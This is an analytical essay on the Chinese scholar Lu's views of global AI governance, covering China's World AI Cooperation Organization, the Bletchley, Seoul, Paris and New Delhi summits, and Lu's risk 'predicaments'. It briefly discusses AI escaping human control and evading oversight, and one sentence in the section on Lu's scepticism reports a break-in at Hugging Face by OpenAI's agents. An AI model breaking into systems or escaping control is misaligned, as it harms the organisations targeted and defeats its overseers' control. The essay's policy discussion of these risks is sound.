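Much of this is right. A university in Dar es Salaam can download an open model, run it on modest hardware and adapt it to Swahili without asking anyone's permission. But American companies publish open models too, and some Chinese companies keep theirs closed. Chinese lab leaders told Graylin, who attended the 2026 conference, that Alibaba had closed certain models for business reasons. Graylin and colleagues also cite July press reports that Beijing was considering limits on exporting its most advanced models. In October the commerce ministry published a draft list of controlled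 AI technologies, though the list exempts those that are already open source. A country that builds its services on Chinese models has no guarantee that the next version will be open.

The claim about China's own hard work also needs qualifying. According to Graylin, training the best Chinese models still depends largely on Nvidia's chips, which the labs reach through partners abroad. The example Lu offers the Global South therefore relies on access to chips that most of those countries don't have.

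Lu's piece doesn't mention the UN, which may mean nothing because the piece is very short. But in its 2023 report, his group wanted the UN to be the main forum, and a new organisation in Shanghai raises the question of whether it still would be. Official accounts at least address this by promising to support the UN.

### Who attends, who drafts and who joins

Lu judges Western arrangements by whether other countries can take part in making the rules. The Shanghai conference had broad international attendance. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counts official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, and 432 foreign speakers among 1,568 experts. Caixin's *U.N. Officials Urge Multilateral AI Rules to Avert Economic Divide* (2026) reports that UN officials at one of the conference's forums urged governments to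 adopt multilateral rules.

WAIC is also a huge trade fair. The city's other summary, Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026), opens with 20.36 billion yuan (about 3 billion dollars) in intended purchases and mentions more than 400,000 visitors, most of whom had no part in writing rules.

China's proposals look least inclusive in how they were drafted. The Initiative is a Chinese government text that other countries could welcome or ignore but had no chance to amend. The organisation's agreement is different in principle because states had to sign it. But in its account of the ceremony, the ministry described the contents and the signatories without explaining who negotiated the wording.

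Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement on the first day, including Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African states, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more that signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia. In November, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) put the total at 38. China became the first of them to approve the agreement when the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress did so on 6 November.

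That is about a fifth of the UN's members, and no major Western democracy is among them. It's also roughly the size of the Freedom Online Coalition, whose task force is on Lu's list of exclusive arrangements. Lu could fairly answer that the terms of entry are what matter. The coalition asks its members to support human rights online, which rules out China and many others. The Shanghai organisation took in eight countries with very different governments within about two weeks. Western states may be absent by choice.

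If so, the fair test for a small circle is whether outsiders could join on acceptable terms, and some developing countries could join some of the Western arrangements on such terms. Lu doesn't apply this test at all.

Outside observers disagree about what China wants from the organisation. Graylin and colleagues describe two views. In the first, China is setting standards and making other countries dependent on it before the UN can agree on anything binding. In the second, the organisation's training and computing plans match a global AI fund that Guterres has proposed, so the two could be combined. Graylin thinks the first view is right about China's intentions and the second is right about what the organisation will do, and recommends that Western countries take part as observers.

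*Shaping AI's Future?*, written before the Initiative, helps to explain why China would want a body of its own. It argues that China wanted to shape norms but had little room to do so in existing forums, because of geopolitics and the forums' liberal democratic values. It says AI was attractive because its institutions, unlike those of world finance, had not yet been built. The paper also notes that Chinese scholars were already discussing new sets of rules, led by China, to go alongside the established ones. The organisation therefore looks at least partly like a response to exclusion, as Lu would say, and also like a bid for leadership.

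Xinhua says the agreement includes a procedure for making decisions but doesn't describe it. If each member has one vote and the budget doesn't depend on China, Laos and Togo could influence what the training covers and whose equipment it uses. If China pays for most of the work, it will probably decide those things whatever the voting rule is.

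## How does Lu judge the AI safety summits and the dangers they address?

Lu's only known judgement of the AI safety summits predates the first one, at Bletchley Park. In their October 2023 report, Lu and colleagues think Britain's real aims for the meeting were to share leadership of the field with the United States and to set up an international AI regulator in London, which would let Britain steer the debate about the rules. They allow that the meeting "may seem" helpful to international rule-making, since Britain said it wanted countries to coordinate on safety standards.

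Their evidence for the first aim is thin. They write that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, "inadvertently revealed" it by speaking of "joint leadership". Those words closely match the UK government's June 2023 press release announcing the summit, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*. In the release, though, the words describe Sunak's meeting with President Biden at the White House that day, which was about the two countries' economies and technology in general. A press release is also a deliberate statement, so Sunak is unlikely to have revealed anything in it inadvertently. Lu's group could have cited a stronger line from the same release, in which Sunak stresses that "likeminded allies" should work on an international framework for AI.

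The claim about London is well supported. Five days later Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. Earlier that month, Eastern Mirror's *UK PM Rishi Sunak planning global AI watchdog* (2023) relayed a report in The Times that Downing Street was considering a world AI authority in London, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Lu's group had welcomed the same model when Guterres backed it, so they objected only to Britain running such an agency.

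TRT World reported that Sunak's spokesperson also said the summit would gather "like-minded countries", but denied that it was a counterweight to China and Russia. A Chinese scholar reading all this in the summer of 2023 had fair reason to be suspicious.

Sunak then invited China. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) recounts that Liz Truss, his predecessor, wrote to ask him to reconsider. He replied that a serious strategy for AI had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. At Bletchley, Britain launched a national institute for testing AI models, but the world regulator was never created.

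### The Hague summit on military AI

Lu's group had already criticised the February 2023 summit on military AI in The Hague for leaving out Russia, but also cited it as a precedent for talks between major powers. They count the summit as part of a Western "alliance of consensus", although the Dutch hosts invited more than 80 countries, and they don't mention that Russia had invaded Ukraine a year earlier.

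The criticism appears in the opening chapter, which describes what rivals are doing, and the precedent appears in the last chapter, which advises Beijing on what it can use. A selective meeting can still be useful, but the authors don't consider that this might also be true of Bletchley.

The Hague process became a less convenient precedent after the follow-up summit in September 2024, where China declined to sign a text that called for humans to make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons (Fortune, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons*, 2024). Two months later, Xi and Biden agreed that nuclear weapons should always stay under human control, as Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University recalls in a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. So China probably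 didn't object to that principle in September. It may have disliked something else in the text, or preferred to settle the matter with Washington directly.

### China at Bletchley

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session on 1 November 2023. The Chinese delegation used the summit to promote the Initiative, which was two weeks old, and asked for more representation for developing countries. It also called the meeting an important platform for dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*.

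Wu also defended the open release of AI models and said that every country has the right to develop and use AI, according to *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023). Bill Drexel, an analyst at a Washington think tank, took the second remark as a reference to American controls on chips.

China signed the summit's declaration on the first day, along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of human control, and said that companies building such models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. They also welcomed help for developing countries to build their own AI capacity. The meeting was small by UN standards, but it was not limited to Western allies. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries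 Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda among the signatories.

The second day was much closer to what Lu's group had expected. Ten countries and the European Union, far fewer governments than had signed the principles, met ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. The governments planned to develop "shared standards" in due course. China took no part in the agreement, and neither did India or any African country (UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023)).

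Chinese officials didn't hold this against the summit for long, if they did at all. Singer (2024) writes in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* that by October 2024 China's leaders "repeatedly praise[d]" Bletchley, and that Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had both called for measures to prevent humans losing control of AI. Singer was arguing for more engagement with China, so he had a reason to stress the good news, but his examples are specific.

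Zeng Yi, a participant from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made a milder version of Lu's complaint when he told the Global Times that the next summit would be better if 40 or more countries attended.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in May 2024. They invited China only to the ministers' session, as Britain had done the year before, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the main declaration without China (Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024)). They backed a network of national AI safety institutes and added "innovation" and "inclusivity" to the agenda.

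The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work out when an AI system poses a "severe risk", for instance because it could help to build biological weapons or evade human oversight. China attended but didn't join them, MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) lists Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and Mexico among the countries that adopted the ministers' statement, so this wasn't simply a case of rich countries shutting out the rest. China's reasons for staying out are unclear.

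When France hosted the summit in Paris in February 2025, it changed the name to the "AI Action Summit". According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the meeting moved away from an exclusive focus on safety and towards getting people to use AI. China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing as Xi's special representative, a far more senior figure than it had sent to Bletchley. China was also one of 58 countries to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States refused to sign (Cao 2025, *China pursues AI development benefiting all*).

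Britain didn't sign either. CGTN (2025) reported that its government felt the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, was asked in Paris why China had no AI safety institute. She said China had set up a network of institutions with government support, which she considered equivalent (CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*).

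In February 2026 India hosted the first summit in the series to be held in the Global South, according to Nolan (2026) in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. India invited China, and this time the United States and China both signed the declaration, along with 87 others. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) reports that the subject had moved decisively from hazards to spreading the benefits of AI.

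The AI Impact Summit in India was close to what Lu's group had asked for, with an agenda of access and development and a developing country as host. But China's presence was limited. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) links this to geopolitical competition. The timing may also have contributed, since the Lunar New Year fell on the summit's second day.

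Over the four summits, China signed the broad statements but did not join the narrower agreements on testing and severe risks. It was absent from the talks on one of these agreements, but it was present for another and still didn't join. A complaint about exclusion explains China's absence from the talks much better than it explains why China didn't join an agreement when it was present.

Lu seems not to have commented publicly on the Bletchley summit after it happened, or on Paris or New Delhi, and it's unclear what he thought of Seoul. His January 2024 list of exclusive arrangements omits the summits, but he had carried that list over from the October report, so the omission proves little.

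### Four predicaments

Lu's view of the dangers is easier to establish, because he set it out under his own name in his essay on AI as a "strategic technology", probably published in early 2024. He sorts the risks into four "predicaments".

- **Survival.** AI might surpass human intelligence, begin to make its own decisions and escape human control. It might then harm or even destroy the people trying to control it.
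- **Security.** States that compete over AI may fall into a security dilemma, in which each one's precautions look like threats to the others. Autonomous weapons may also fail to tell soldiers from civilians.
- **Development.** The gains go first to big platform companies, which already have the data and computing power, while machines replace workers. Lu cites an estimate by Morgan Stanley that AI could affect about 44 per cent of the labour force within a few years.
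- **Governance.** Criminals use AI for fraud, hacking and disinformation, and the law hasn't settled who is liable when a driverless car crashes or who owns what a model writes.

Lu is partly sceptical about the fear that AI could cause human extinction. He attributes it partly to science fiction and partly to the difficulty of understanding a complicated technology, which together produce a "technology panic". He adds that the fear grows because AI systems are opaque and generate false information. But he doesn't dismiss it, and he credits the debate with pushing companies to ask for regulation and governments to write laws sooner. He concludes that whether AI proves destructive depends on whether people can master it.

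This explains where the fear comes from but doesn't show that it's mistaken. People may have got the idea of a rogue machine from films, but a real machine could still go rogue. The opacity he mentions also counts against his scepticism, since nobody can rule out dangerous behaviour in a system they don't understand. And he opens the same essay by saying that AI shares the destructive power of nuclear weapons. Since then, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents has made the loss of control look much less like science fiction.

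Lu concludes that the four predicaments are no reason to halt development. He thinks they all rest on a static view, which covers what AI might do but leaves out how quickly governance is being built up. He wants governments and companies to work faster to understand the technology and get better at governing it, through technical standards, monitoring of how AI systems behave in use, and more research on interpretability and harmful behaviour.

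That only works if governance improves faster than the technology does. A few months earlier, his group had written that the gap between the governance AI needs and what states can deliver was widening. Lu could say that more money and attention would close the gap, but he doesn't indicate how anyone would notice if they didn't, or what should happen then. His better argument is that AI is so valuable to states that development will only accelerate. If nobody can stop it, there is little point in debating whether to, and the useful work is making it safer. But this is a forecast about how governments behave, and governments that believe it are less likely to try to stop development.

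### Technical safety

The 2023 report gives more detail on how to make AI safer and calls for three things. "Scalable supervision" means people can oversee AI while it is being developed, used and updated. "Mechanism interpretability" means they can understand how a system reaches its decisions. A "hazard capability test" looks for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, so that developers can reduce the risk.

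These are real research problems, and the ten governments at Bletchley agreed to work on the last of them a few weeks later. So Lu's group and the summit's hosts had fairly similar views on the substance of safety.

The treatment is a bit superficial, however. Researchers usually use "scalable oversight" to mean the problem of how people can supervise a system whose work they can no longer check themselves, but in the report it sounds more like ordinary regulation. The report also says that considerable work has been done on all three, but most of its examples are of other kinds of work, such as an international standard on AI terminology and a telecoms framework from China Telecom, neither of which would help determine whether a model could design a pathogen.

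The chapters describe *value alignment*, the problem of making AI pursue what people actually want, as one of the major challenges in AI safety. They also quote the 2023 statement by researchers and business leaders that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and express none of the scepticism in Lu's essay. The chapters are unsigned, so the difference may be between Lu and a co-author.

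### Two paths to general intelligence

In June 2026, Lu returned to advanced AI with an essay in English on how China and the United States are approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn and reason across many fields. The essay appeared in the volume by Xiao and colleagues.

Lu describes the American path as "model-centric". A handful of large companies concentrate money and computing power on improving the best models, and the government helps with strategy, basic research and data centres. Lu thinks this approach is good at producing breakthroughs, but everyone relies on the same technical route, so it would be hard to change course if that route stopped working. He also thinks concentrating so much computing power and data makes the ethical and security concerns worse.

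In Lu's account, China treats general intelligence as infrastructure. The state coordinates computing networks, data and practical uses, and AI spreads through factories and public services. This should be more stable and easier to control, but coordination takes a lot of resources and nobody can say when a breakthrough will come. Lu doesn't rank the two approaches and considers both rational under great uncertainty.

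He also says that China's strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI. But in his earlier essay, he quoted the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, telling officials in April 2023 to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), the standard Chinese term for AGI. He may not count a meeting statement as a strategic document, but the contrast with the United States is still less sharp than he makes it.

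The safety advantage he sees in the Chinese path is also debatable. Spreading AI through the economy avoids relying on a few companies, but it doesn't make a dangerous model safer, and it puts the technology into power grids and hospitals, where a fault can do more damage.

Lu's main view has not changed. He still assumes that development will continue and that states should manage the risks. In the earlier essay he was already warning that progress might stall and that nobody should expect it to be steady. His tone towards the United States is very different, though. Earlier he wrote of American "hegemonism" and of the need for a great power to stay in the leading group, and now he declines to say which path is better. The audience may explain most of this difference, since the first essay was for Chinese readers and the second appeared in a volume that grew out of a dialogue with the Brookings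 Institution in Washington.

Lu doesn't discuss extinction or loss of control in his 2026 essay. Two of his fellow contributors discuss loss of control, and Xiao Qian argues that some risks are too large for any country to handle alone. Lu's essay is short and on another subject, so we can't infer from the omission whether he shares their views.

### Should a small group go first?

The case for letting a small group act first is mostly practical. Testing a model before its release requires access to it, which means dealing with the company that built it and the government that has authority over that company. In 2023 most of those companies were American. Ten governments could meet them at Bletchley and agree on a plan in an afternoon, while a conference of 193 states would probably have taken much longer.

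The summits also suggest that agreements get vaguer as more countries join. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries promised to define severe risks. In Paris, 58 countries signed a text that Britain refused to sign because it found the wording too vague. The Paris hosts had also changed the topic, so the size of the group may not be the whole explanation. But if a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, a rough test this year would be more useful than one that every country approves in five years.

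However, a country can be harmed by a model it had no say in. A pathogen made with a model's help would reach Lagos whether or not Nigeria had helped to write the tests. The group that writes the tests also decides which harms count, and it will naturally think first of harms to its own members, so fraud in Hausa may not be a priority. At Bletchley, the governments planned to share test results with other countries where a model would be in use, but only when they judged it safe to do so.

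Leaving out China creates a different problem, because China has its own frontier developers. Many countries now build on Chinese open models, and thresholds agreed without Beijing will not bind the companies that make them. This argument serves Lu better than an appeal to fairness, because even a government that cares only about safety has to take it seriously.

Robert Trager of Oxford, whom Henshall interviewed, thinks rivals can cooperate on a shared danger without becoming friends. His example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported during the Cold War. Drexel is less hopeful, and says American diplomats complain that China puts its wider contest with the United States ahead of common problems.

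Lu's writing allows for a small group to start early, since his own group also recommended direct talks with Washington and London on AI safety. He hasn't said who should test the most dangerous models while the UN prepares, or whether China should accept a test it didn't help write.
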